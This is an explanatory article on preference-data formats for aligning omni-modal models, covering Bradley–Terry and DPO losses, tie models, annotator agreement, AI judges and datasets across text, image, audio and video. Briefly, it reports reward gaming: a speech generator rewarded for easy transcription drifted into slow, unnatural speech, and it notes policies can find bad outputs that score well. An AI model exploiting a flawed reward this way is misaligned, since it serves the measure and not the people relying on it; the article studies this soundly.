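# Preference data formats for aligning one model across text, image, audio and video

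## What is preference data, and what must it record across modalities?

Preference data are records of which AI model outputs people prefer. Developers use them late in training, when a model can already write sentences or draw pictures, to push it towards outputs that people find correct, useful, safe or pleasant. This stage is called alignment. The method became widespread with chatbots, so a typical record holds only text. Newer models also take in and produce images, audio and video. Each of these four kinds of input or output is called a modality, and a model that handles all four is called omni-modal. Aligning such a model requires human judgements about outputs in every modality, recorded in a form that one training process can use.

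Developers could instead pay people to write ideal answers and train the model to copy them, and they usually do that first. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that copying is limited because politeness, tone and creativity have no single correct response to imitate, and because people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write a perfect one. Comparison has an even greater advantage outside text, since most people can tell which of two recordings of rain sounds real but very few could make one.

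### From a prompt to a label

Liu and colleagues use a real record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. In it, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that the user should check a recent source. The label marks GPT-4's answer as the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair. The simplest kind of label, a binary label, records only which response is better.

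The record doesn't include why the person chose this answer. Zuma left office in 2018, so the person may have wanted the right name. But GPT-4's answer was also longer and more careful, and someone who prefers such answers would have given the same label.

An invented example for audio is the request "a dog barks twice, then a door slams". The model generates two clips of about five seconds each. In clip A, the dog barks twice and then the door slams, but a hiss runs through the whole recording. Clip B sounds clean, but the door slams first. An annotator listens to both and picks A. The record has the same structure as the one about South Africa, except that the two responses are audio files.

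Prompts can include other modalities too. For a question about a picture, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, treat the question and image together as the prompt, followed by a chosen and a rejected response, both in text. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, add a fifth entry to the record, a written criterion for judging that particular pair. They also allow a third label, for a tie.

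### Reward model and policy

Training on such records usually involves two models, a policy and a reward model. The policy is the model that the developers want to align. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and here the action is a whole response. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would like better. Liu and colleagues describe the common way to build a reward model, which is to replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small layer that produces one score.

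The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they have the instruction-following model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

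The second step needs a rule that connects scores with labels, because the annotator wrote down a choice and no scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If clip A has a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, the difference is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

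Training makes the labels in the data more probable under the reward model. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model gave A a probability of 0.73. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction is much larger.

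Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, as do −5 and −6. As Liu and colleagues note, adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so a score has no natural zero point. This makes it awkward to compare the score of a sound clip with the score of a poem.

The reward model approximates human preferences imperfectly, so a policy trained in the third step only to maximize the reward score can move far from ordinary responses and produce bad outputs that score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. A constant, β, sets the size of the penalty.

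### DPO, GRPO and best-of-N

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective just described, reward minus penalty. Mathematicians already knew the policy that maximises it: the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes β times the logarithm of a ratio, namely the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's probability for it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is practically impossible to compute. But the two responses in a pair share a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

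loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

where the log-ratio of a response y to a prompt x is log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy.

Each training step pushes the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the starting model. The push is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-ratios widens, even if the preferred response becomes less probable in absolute terms. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on text models of up to 6 billion parameters, in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, and report that it did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning.

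*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for a text model that solves mathematics problems. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response receives a score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 therefore become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

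In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Because this leaves the policy unchanged, *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes it with methods that use extra computation at inference time. A larger N raises the expected score but takes more computation to generate the responses, a trade-off that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) aims to manage.

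DPO trains directly on preference pairs, while GRPO and best-of-N need a score for each response. A reward model trained on human comparisons normally supplies those scores.

### Understanding tasks and generation tasks

In an understanding task, the model answers in text about an image, sound or video, and in a generation task, it produces one from a prompt. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that build several modalities into one network, describes generation as more demanding because the output has to match the request and also look or sound plausible.

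The usual list of input-output combinations comes from *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), whose dataset of 200,000 preference records covers eight of them. Text to text is ordinary chat. Text and image to text, text and video to text, and text and audio to text are understanding tasks. Text to image, text to video and text to audio are generation tasks. The eighth, text and image to text and image, combines understanding and generation, as when a user sends a photograph and wants an illustrated explanation. The reward model benchmark by Jin and colleagues covers seven of these eight. It omits the mixed combination and adds image editing and three-dimensional objects, for a total of nine.

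A dataset can cover all eight combinations even if no model does. Ji and colleagues had no open omni-modal model to train, so they ran their experiments on five separate models, each for one or two of the combinations. The situation had improved by May 2026, but of the more than forty models with published designs that An and colleagues list, none produces all four modalities. Much of what is known about preference data for an omni-modal model therefore comes from models that cover only some of the combinations.

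### One loss, many reasons

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the scores of two responses, so it applies equally to text, images, audio and video. DPO likewise needs only the probabilities that two models give to two responses. Ji and colleagues therefore call the standard methods "modality-agnostic". Jin and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to train an open model that accepts text, images, audio and video. They froze the parts that encode pictures and sound, and trained the language part and a scoring layer.

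DPO uses the probability that a model gives to a whole response. A text model gives each word or word fragment a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the response. The same method works for a model such as Chameleon, which represents an image as a sequence of 1,024 discrete tokens. Many image and video generators use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. These models don't provide the probability directly, so Diffusion-DPO, one of the adaptations that An and colleagues list, uses an estimate.

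The larger difficulty is the judgement itself. In every modality, Ji and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether the response follows the prompt, whether it respects logical and physical rules, and how much information it gives. The other criteria depend on the modality. Text has to be clear. Video needs smooth transitions between frames, coherent events and natural motion. Audio needs good sound quality and a steady tone and rhythm. For speech, An and colleagues add intelligibility, prosody (the rise and fall of the voice) and similarity to the intended speaker. Someone comparing two violin clips may decide on timbre alone, the quality that makes a violin sound like a violin. Timbre has no counterpart in an answer about the South African president, which is judged mostly on whether the name is right.

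A binary label records only that clip A won. The reward model needs many other pairs to learn whether the order of the sounds, the hiss or something else decided the choice. That may be manageable with one modality and a few thousand similar prompts. Ji and colleagues argue that it gets harder with each added modality, because each brings its own qualities to trade off against each other. They also found that people agreed with each other less often outside text.

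### What an annotator can write down

The obvious remedy is to record more than which clip won. The table below shows the invented pair of clips labeled in each format from the literature.

| Format | Label for clip A (right order, hiss) and clip B (wrong order, clean) |
|---|---|
| Binary label | A is better |
| Tie | Equally good, from an annotator who minds the hiss as much as the wrong order |
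| Graded comparison | A is slightly better |
| Absolute score, 0 to 3 | A: 2. B: 1 |
| Critique | A: right sounds in the right order, but hiss throughout; remove the noise. B: clean, but the door slams too early; move it to the end |
| Criterion | "Judge only how clean the recording is": B is better |
| Rubric, 0 to 3 on each point | Follows the prompt: A 3, B 1. Sound quality: A 1, B 3. Smoothness: A 2, B 2 |

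A rubric is a fixed list of criteria that annotators apply to every response, whereas a single criterion applies to one pair and can reverse which response they prefer. Datasets often combine formats. For example, Ji and colleagues collected preferences, scores from 0 to 3 on each quality with a written rationale, and a critique with suggested changes.

Not all of the richer formats fit the losses above. In their basic form, Bradley–Terry and DPO take a winner and a loser, so ties and grades require a modified loss. A pair of different absolute scores converts easily, since 2 beats 1, but the scores can't be recovered from the binary label. A person or model must turn a critique into a preference or a better response before either loss can use it. A rubric can still leave open which response is better. In the table, each clip gets six points, so someone must decide how much a door that slams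 too early should count against a hiss.

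## How are preference labels collected, and how often do annotators agree?

An annotator has to listen to both recordings of the barking dog to label the pair, which takes longer than skimming two short text answers. The label is also less reliable, because people agree less often about sound than about text.

### What annotators do in each modality

Text is the easiest modality to label. The annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Both answers stay on the screen, so the annotator can skim them, reread a sentence and check one against the other.

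Annotators can take in a picture in a moment and see several on one screen, so they can rank several pictures instead of choosing between two. A ranking of four pictures produces six preference pairs. Ji and colleagues note that most text-to-image datasets record either a ranking or a binary label. They also mention one dataset whose annotators pointed out the regions of a picture that didn't match the prompt.

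When the prompt contains an image and the responses are text, the annotator has to check each response against the image. For LLaVA-RLHF, a 2023 dataset that Amirloo and colleagues describe, crowdworkers compared two responses and chose the one that matched the image better and contained less invented detail.

Annotators comparing two audio clips have to play one and then the other. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* that listeners can't skim a recording as they would a page, and that they may give too much weight to what they heard last. Video has the same problem, and annotators may also have to notice a jump between frames, a movement that breaks the laws of physics and a story that stops making sense, then remember all of it while the second video plays.

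The question also affects what annotators hear. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) collected preferences from public users of MusicLM, a Google model that turns written descriptions into music. A user typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips, and could give a trophy to one of them. The researchers gave no instructions because they wanted each user's overall taste rather than a judgment of a feature chosen in advance. They kept a pair only if the user had listened to both clips.

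In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), participants heard two 10-second clips and chose one, with no option for a tie. Each person answered three questions about which clip they preferred and three about which one matched the text better. For *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge music, annotators compared two clips, recorded how confident they were and could add a comment.

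The human labels for *CMI-RewardBench* cover musicality and match to the prompt separately. The clip that won on musicality also won on match to the prompt in about 82% of votes, which measures agreement between the two criteria rather than between annotators. In the remaining 18% or so, the criteria gave different results, and a single overall choice would have recorded only the result for whichever criterion mattered more to the listener.

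Researchers can also ask raters for scores instead of choices. In addition to collecting trophy choices, Cideron and colleagues had three raters score each clip in a separate set from 1 to 5 for acoustic quality alone, so that a catchy tune couldn't raise the score of a bad recording. Broukhim and colleagues prefer direct comparisons where possible. They argue that people who rate clips one at a time tend to judge each clip against the ones they've just heard rather than a fixed standard.

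### The main datasets

The table lists the newest datasets first. Counts for the older image-text sets come from Amirloo and colleagues, and the HH-RLHF count comes from *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The sets below align-anything-200k are mainly of historical interest because the models that produced their responses are now several generations old.

| Dataset | Year | Modality | Contents | Label | Who labelled |
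|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CMI-RewardBench* | 2026 | Music | Pairs of clips | Choice on musicality and on match to the prompt, confidence, comment | People |
| Anyprefer-V1 | 2025 | Text, text about images, robot control | 58,000 pairs | Preferred and rejected response | Mostly GPT-4o with tools |
| MusicPrefs | 2025 | Music | Pairs of clips from different generators | Choice on musicality and on fidelity | People |
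| align-anything-200k | 2024 | Text, image, audio, video | 200,000 records | Binary label, scores from 0 to 3, critique | People and AI models |
| MusicLM user preferences | 2024 | Music | 300,000 pairs | Binary label | Users |
| POVID | 2024 | Text about images | 17,000 pairs | Correct answer and damaged copy | GPT-4V made the damaged copies |
| VLFeedback | 2023 | Text about images | 80,000 samples | Ranking | GPT-4V |
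| RLHF-V | 2023 | Text about images | 5,700 records | Corrected answer and original | People |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 2023 | Text about images | 10,000 pairs | Binary label | People |
| HPDv2 | 2023 | Images | 798,000 comparisons | Binary label | People |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Text | 161,000 pairs | Binary label | People |

Only align-anything-200k covers all four modalities. People labelled the audio sets, which are all about music. AI models have mostly labelled text and text about images.

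Broukhim and colleagues confirm that there is little preference-learning work on audio. They examined about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio, against 157 that applied it to something else. Half of the 30 were about recognising emotion, mostly in speech, and only nine were about generating audio. Six datasets in their review contained direct comparisons between recordings, and four of those were public. The largest set of music preferences in the table, the MusicLM users' choices, was not public. They ran their search in March 2025, kept only the most-cited preprints and had one person screen the papers, so the exact share is uncertain, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that audio is little studied.

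### Pairs that nobody compared

Some rows in the table involve no comparison between responses. Amirloo and colleagues distinguish ranking, where someone judges finished responses, from construction, where someone deliberately makes a response better or worse. RLHF-V annotators corrected mistakes in a model's answer, so the corrected answer became the preferred response and the original became the rejected one. POVID did the reverse, starting with answers assumed to be right and using GPT-4V to insert errors, such as an object with the wrong attributes.

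Amirloo and colleagues developed a cheaper method that needs neither people nor a second large model. They block part of the model's access to the image while it writes an answer, so the answer becomes a guess based on what such pictures usually show. If it differs from the preferred response in meaning and not only in style, it becomes the rejected response. On a range of image-understanding benchmarks, models trained on these pairs were competitive with models trained on published datasets.

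Researchers have built audio pairs in similar ways. Broukhim and colleagues describe a musical accompaniment project that treated the original melody and chords as preferred and the same melody with random chords as rejected. The SpeechAlign project treated real speech as preferred and synthetic speech as rejected. For emotional speech, when the target was sadness, researchers have used a sad reading as preferred and a neutral one as rejected.

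Constructed pairs are easy to label, and the labels are often dependable because the researcher knows what went wrong in the rejected response. But the labels reflect the researcher's assumptions rather than a listener's preferences. Broukhim and colleagues note that random chords meant to be the rejected response sometimes fit the melody quite well, which makes the label wrong. When the chords clash badly, the choice is so easy that a reward model learns little from it. Adding more constructed pairs may not help either. In the SpeechAlign experiments, 250,000 pairs worked no better than 50,000.

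### How align-anything-200k was made

Ji and colleagues wanted one procedure that would work for every modality. They started with prompts from 24 existing datasets, including AudioCaps for sound and VidProM for video. They then used models such as GPT-4o to revise the prompts for each task, for example by putting more emphasis on change over time in video prompts and on sound quality in audio prompts.

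They then collected responses from 27 models, spread unevenly over the eight tasks. Eight text models supplied the ordinary chat responses. Text to video had four generators and text to audio had three. Only two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B, answered questions about video, and a single model, Chameleon-7B, produced all the responses that mixed text and images. If one of two models wins most of the comparisons, a reward model could score well by learning to recognise that model's style.

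In the third step, annotators judged every response on prompt adherence, rule conformity and information richness. They also judged text on clarity, sound clips on sound quality and consistency over time, and videos on four more criteria, including aesthetics (such as lighting and colour). For responses that combined text and images, they also judged whether the two fit together.

Annotators scored each response on every criterion and wrote a reason for each score, so their workload depended on how many criteria the modality had. Under the published list of criteria, two text answers need eight scores, two audio clips need ten and two videos need fourteen. Annotators then wrote a critique of each response.

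People and AI models shared the scoring and the critiques. GPT-4o helped with text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped with audio and video. Both models also supplied some of the responses, so they could bias the labels if they favoured their own way of writing. For questions about video or audio, Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of only two models whose answers were in the data. The 45 human annotators were a partial safeguard, although Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked diversity.

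### How often the annotators agreed

To check the labels, Ji and colleagues sampled 100 pairs from each task and had ten annotators compare the responses, both with and without critiques.

| Task | Agreement without critiques (%) | Agreement with critiques (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 74.1 ± 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Text and image to text | 62.5 ± 7.3 | 70.5 ± 3.4 | 8.0 |
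| Text to image | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 69.2 ± 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7 ± 7.7 | 68.3 ± 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Text and video to text | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 67.2 ± 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Text to video | 60.8 ± 4.6 | 65.8 ± 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Text and audio to text | 61.8 ± 6.9 | 68.6 ± 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Text to audio | 58.7 ± 5.8 | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 5.6 |

Without critiques, agreement is ten points lower on tasks that include anything besides text. The seven remaining tasks have similar agreement rates, and given the margins, their order may be due to chance. Agreement was low even when people compared two written answers about a picture, a video or a sound, so differences in taste over pictures and sounds can't be the only cause. Annotators also have to work out which answer is true to the image or recording, which leaves more room for mistakes.

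Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so the gap in agreement between text and text-to-audio is larger than it looks from the raw percentages. Agreement is about 23 points above chance for text but only about 9 for text-to-audio. With critiques, the margins are about 24 and 14 points.

It isn't clear exactly what the percentages count. The appendix gives no formula, and Ji and colleagues discuss the test as part of an analysis of agreement between people and AI models. One possibility is that the figure is the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same response. Suppose that each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability p, and that p is the same for every pair. Two annotators then agree with probability

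p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 58.7% when p is about 0.71, and 73.2% when p is about 0.84. But the figure might instead compare each annotator's choice with the label already in the dataset. In that case, 58.7% means that annotators disagreed with the dataset's label for sound about four times in ten, which would be a much worse result for anyone training on those labels.

### Do critiques inform people or lead them?

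Ji and colleagues conclude that critiques capture preferences more precisely and therefore make labels more consistent. They may be right. In the invented dog example, an annotator distracted by the hiss might not notice that the door slams before the dog barks in clip B. A critique that mentions the order gives the annotator a reason to replay the clip and hear the mistake.

But agreement would also rise if annotators just followed the critique. Suppose they read that the hiss ruins clip A. They could all hear the hiss already, so they learn nothing new about the clip, but some may still switch to clip B because they read a confident judgment of how much the hiss should matter. Ten people who read the same critique would then agree more often, but their labels would be no closer to what listeners want.

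The results fit both explanations to some extent. Text agreement rose by only 0.9 points, while the other tasks gained between 5 and 8. If annotators followed any critique they saw, text should have gained more than it did. But people are more likely to rely on someone else's opinion when they're unsure, and annotators were much less sure outside text. The narrower margins in the second column also fit both explanations, since annotators' judgments would become more alike whether they noticed the same fault or followed the same advice.

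Ji and colleagues don't explain how the annotators saw the critiques. If each annotator wrote a critique before choosing, the gain probably came from closer attention, but if all ten read the same prepared critique, it is much more likely to have led them. Because AI models wrote some of the dataset's feedback, the annotators may partly have been agreeing with GPT-4o or Gemini.

Researchers could separate the two effects by putting a known fault in one clip and giving half the annotators a critique that argues for that clip. Annotators who use critiques to find things out would listen again and reject the critique, while those who merely follow it would choose the faulty clip and agree with each other. Until someone runs such a test, the second column is good evidence that critiques make labels more uniform, but weaker evidence that they make labels more accurate.

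### The 60% figure for music

In the best-known measurement of agreement on musical taste, members of Cideron and colleagues' team listened to 156 pairs from the MusicLM data and matched the user's choice 60% of the time. For comparison, they cite agreement of 73% to 77% on a set of text summaries. Broukhim and colleagues repeat these results as 60% "annotator agreement" for music and 75% for summaries, and suggest that judging audio may be inherently more subjective than judging text.

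The original test doesn't quite support that reading, because it compared researchers with users who had chosen the prompts and knew what they wanted. Cideron and colleagues give the example of "upbeat workout music", which could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat. A user who had technopop in mind would choose that clip, while a researcher who saw only the prompt might reasonably choose the other. The 60% therefore reflects differences in both taste and information. A fairer comparison with text would have two people who hadn't chosen the prompts judge the same clips.

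The sample was also small. With 156 pairs, the margin of error is nearly eight points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%. Even 68% is below the figure for summaries. Users also gave out trophies only when they chose to, which probably excluded many pairs with no clear winner, so agreement on all the pairs that MusicLM produced might well have been lower.

Ji and colleagues found 58.7% for text to audio, which is close to 60% even though the task and the people were different. This makes it more believable that untrained listeners' choices between generated sounds are noisy. But neither study cleanly measures how often two listeners with the same instructions agree.

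Noisy labels can still be useful. Cideron and colleagues trained a reward model on 285,000 of the users' choices and tested it on the other 15,000, where it also predicted the winner 60% of the time. After they used it to train the music generator, raters in a listening test preferred the new version to the original in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. A weak signal in each pair can become clear over hundreds of thousands of pairs, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

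Smaller datasets can't rely on averaging as much. Older research on emotion in speech offers some remedies, which Broukhim and colleagues would like to see in newer work on generated audio. One is to keep a pair only if enough annotators agree on it. Another is to turn two scores into a preference pair only if they are far enough apart. On a five-point scale, a minimum gap of one or two points worked well, but a larger minimum made the trained model worse. Annotators of emotion also agreed more when they heard longer segments, although the study compared only segments of one, three and five seconds.

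This filtering shrinks the dataset. It also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ, which may be a large part of a music collection. A model trained only on pairs that everyone agrees about would learn to avoid hiss and wrong notes, but not much about what makes a song good.

Preference labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* surveyed fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services. Broukhim and colleagues found that most audio studies covered only English or Mandarin, although accents and ways of expressing emotion differ widely between cultures. High agreement within such a group would be weak evidence of what listeners elsewhere prefer.

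### Labels from AI models

Collecting human labels is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a model choose the better response. The simplest way is to have the model being trained judge its own responses. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can make existing mistakes worse, since a model that wrongly identifies a kiwi in a picture will also choose the response that mentions the kiwi.

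Anyprefer uses a separate judge model, GPT-4o, to label preferences. For each prompt, the policy writes five responses, and GPT-4o gathers evidence with outside tools before scoring them. For a text question, it can use web search and an existing reward model. For a photograph, one tool writes a short caption and others detect the objects and mark where they are. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

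GPT-4o, in another role, then rates the pair's quality. If the rating is too low, the system rewrites the instructions to both the policy and the judge and tries again. Pairs that pass go into DPO training, and the improved policy can then produce responses for the next round. Zhou and colleagues collected 58,000 pairs this way without human annotators. For medical images, however, the policy was too weak to write good answers, so existing correct answers served as the preferred responses and the policy supplied only the rejected ones.

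To test the judge, people checked 200 examples of text about images. The judge was right 89.6% of the time with tools and rewritten instructions, and 67.2% of the time without them. However, the two figures come from different sets of 100 hand-picked examples. The tools and feedback had also helped produce the set with the higher score, so those pairs may have been easier to judge.

The effect on the trained models was smaller. A policy's average score on questions about images rose from 67.90 with GPT-4o alone to 68.82 with tools and 69.61 with tools and rewritten instructions. The score on medical images rose more, from 23.35 to 30.60. More accurate labels evidently help, but a gain of 22 points in the judge can lead to a gain of less than two points in the policy.

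Anyprefer-V1 contains no audio or video. The approach works for photographs because a detector can check whether an object, such as a kiwi, is in the picture. For music, it would need tools that can assess whether a chord is good or a performance is lively.

### What automatic judges miss in sound and motion

Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, show how far existing audio measures are from this. They damaged music in controlled steps and checked whether each measure ranked the versions correctly, where a perfect ranking scored 1. One test added increasing amounts of noise to pop songs. Another kept the recording clean but shifted the pitch and timing of the notes.

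The standard measure for generated music, Fréchet Audio Distance, estimates how far a collection of clips is from a collection of real music. Averaged over several underlying audio models, it scored 0.91 at detecting noise but only 0.44 at detecting wrong notes, with very large differences between the models. Huang and colleagues compared its ranking of music generators with people's ranking, using human choices from their MusicPrefs dataset, and found a correlation of only 0.14. Their new measure reached 0.62.

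These measures rate whole collections of clips, while a preference label compares two clips. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025) tests individual pairs from the same dataset. The researchers used a Meta model that scores audio for enjoyment, usefulness, production complexity and production quality, and checked whether people had preferred the clip with the higher score. They report "very poor agreement" for all four scores, where guessing would achieve 50%. The scores would therefore be a poor substitute for people's choices in this dataset. The Meta model learned from human ratings, but it may have learned them badly, or its raters may have wanted something different from the people who labelled MusicPrefs.

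A judge's score can also fail to reflect how a piece of music develops. Cideron and colleagues measured how well music matched its prompt using a model trained on 10-second clips. They cut each 30-second piece into three parts, scored each part separately and averaged the scores. Reordering the parts wouldn't change the average, so it can't show whether they come in the order requested by a prompt like "starts quietly and builds to a loud finish".

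Some judges also mix up two qualities. The reward model in *CMI-RewardBench* scores musicality and match to the prompt separately, but the two scores have a rank correlation of about 0.85. The two qualities often go together in human labels as well, but *CMI-RewardBench* reports that the model doesn't fully separate them when they conflict. The model also tends to give classical, jazz and pop higher musicality scores than electronic or experimental music. This may not matter much when both pieces in a pair are from the same genre, and the paper found that it affected comparisons less than scores.

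Training a policy on an incomplete measure can make its speech worse in ways the measure misses. Broukhim and colleagues describe a speech generator whose developers rewarded it for being easy to transcribe. It began to speak more slowly and pronounce words more carefully, which made it sound less natural. The reward was based on transcription errors, so it did not penalize this change.

For video, Ji and colleagues report that AI models could partly replace human judgement on some modality-specific dimensions, but that the models agreed less with people once a task went beyond text. The study used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, so newer models may do better. But even a newer model can't detect a jerk that happens between frames if it receives only a few frames per second, and a model that reads a written description of a video can assess only the movements that the description mentions.

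Zhou and colleagues used geometry to evaluate motion in robot control. A tool located each object in the image, and GPT-4o used the coordinates to write formulas that penalised collisions, failed grasps and inefficient paths. Combining these formulas with rewritten instructions raised the average score on four simulated tasks from 28.0 to 40.5. One task was to put an aubergine in a basket, and coordinates are enough to check whether the aubergine ended up there. It is much harder to write a formula for whether a person in a generated video walks naturally, so for now someone still has to watch the video to judge that.

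## What does a binary comparison lose, and what do ties and grades recover?

An annotator comparing two videos may find one far better, or may hesitate and pick one almost at random, but the binary label is the same either way. Similarly, in one pair of sound clips, clip A might be slightly crisper than clip B, while in another, clip A is just as crisp but clip B is static throughout. The annotator would write "A is better" for both pairs.

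The reward model gets the same correction from both labels. If it scores A one point above B in each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 for both, and training widens the gap. Training still widens a gap of 2 or 5 points, though by less, because the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Neither label shows that A should stay only slightly ahead in the first pair.

Developers can recover the strength of a preference by asking many people about the same pair. If 55 people out of 100 choose A, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of 0.2 between the two scores, and if 95 choose A, it implies 2.9. But this takes a hundred labels per pair, while the MusicLM data contain one user's choice for each. A reward model trained on such data can learn how strong a preference is only from similar pairs.

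Binary labels also force people to choose between responses that seem equal. Suppose ten listeners hear no difference between two clips and each picks one at random. The most likely result is five votes for each. Ten other listeners might also split evenly because five prefer technopop and five prefer guitar. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell indifference from divided tastes. With a tie option, the first group would mostly record ties and the second would not.

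### A threshold for ties

The usual models of ties are decades older than DPO. Rao and Kupper published one in 1967, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind it. Some judges can't detect small differences, so they declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a certain threshold, α. If d is the gap between the two scores, r_A − r_B, the three probabilities are

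P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

When α is zero, the model has no ties and reduces to Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 (about 1.1), so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 1, A wins 47.5% of the time, B wins 11%, and the remaining 41.5% are ties. At a gap of 3, A wins 87% of the time and only 11% are ties.

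With a loss that allows ties, labelling A the winner still widens the gap between the scores of A and B, but labelling the pair a tie pulls the gap towards zero. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no label with this effect, because every label must be a win for A or B.

Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

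P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−d + 2ν e^(−d/2))

Here ν sets how common ties are. Davidson wanted ties to leave the odds between the two responses unchanged. At a gap of 1, A wins about 2.7 times as often as B in the Bradley–Terry model, and Davidson's model keeps that ratio however many ties there are. In Rao and Kupper's model, with α at 1.1, the ratio is about 4.4 at the same gap.

This difference matters when developers discard ties, as they often do. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose DPO training used only pairs with a response rated "better" or "significantly better". If people behave as Davidson assumed, discarding ties wastes data but doesn't distort what remains. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, the remaining pairs exaggerate the preference, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would estimate a gap of about 1.5 where the true gap is 1.

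Forcing a choice can cause the opposite error and make the estimated gap too small. In Rao and Kupper's model, annotators who follow even the faintest impression give exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the estimated gap is correct. If they choose at random whenever they can't hear a difference, the estimate falls to about 0.8. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses how a mismatched model biases the measured strength of preferences and proposes a correction. It also calls for preference datasets in which people have marked ties, which would show how annotators behave.

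The share of ties also varies between kinds of comparison. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019), a statistics paper, notes that different applications need different values of Davidson's parameter. An omni-modal dataset could easily need a separate value for each modality.

### What happens when DPO gets ties

Chen and colleagues tested ties on two text tasks, translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a pair with a clear winner. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, although the slightly higher-scoring one still counted as the winner.

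Ordinary DPO did worse with the tied pairs included, and the best systems in Chinese-to-English translation, French-to-English translation and summarisation were trained only on pairs with a clear preference. Adding the ties also kept the trained model closer to the reference policy.

The second effect follows from the mathematics of DPO. If people would choose each response half the time, the ideal DPO policy keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference policy. Half the pairs in the translation data were such ties, and training on them pushed the model toward keeping the reference policy's ratios.

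Chen and colleagues then marked the tied pairs as ties and replaced the Bradley–Terry formula inside DPO with Rao and Kupper's formula, and separately with Davidson's. With either formula, adding ties no longer reduced performance, and the model again stayed closer to the reference policy. Developers therefore don't have to discard ties, although this result doesn't show that ties improve a model. Staying close to the reference policy can still be useful in itself, which is why developers penalize moving away from it.

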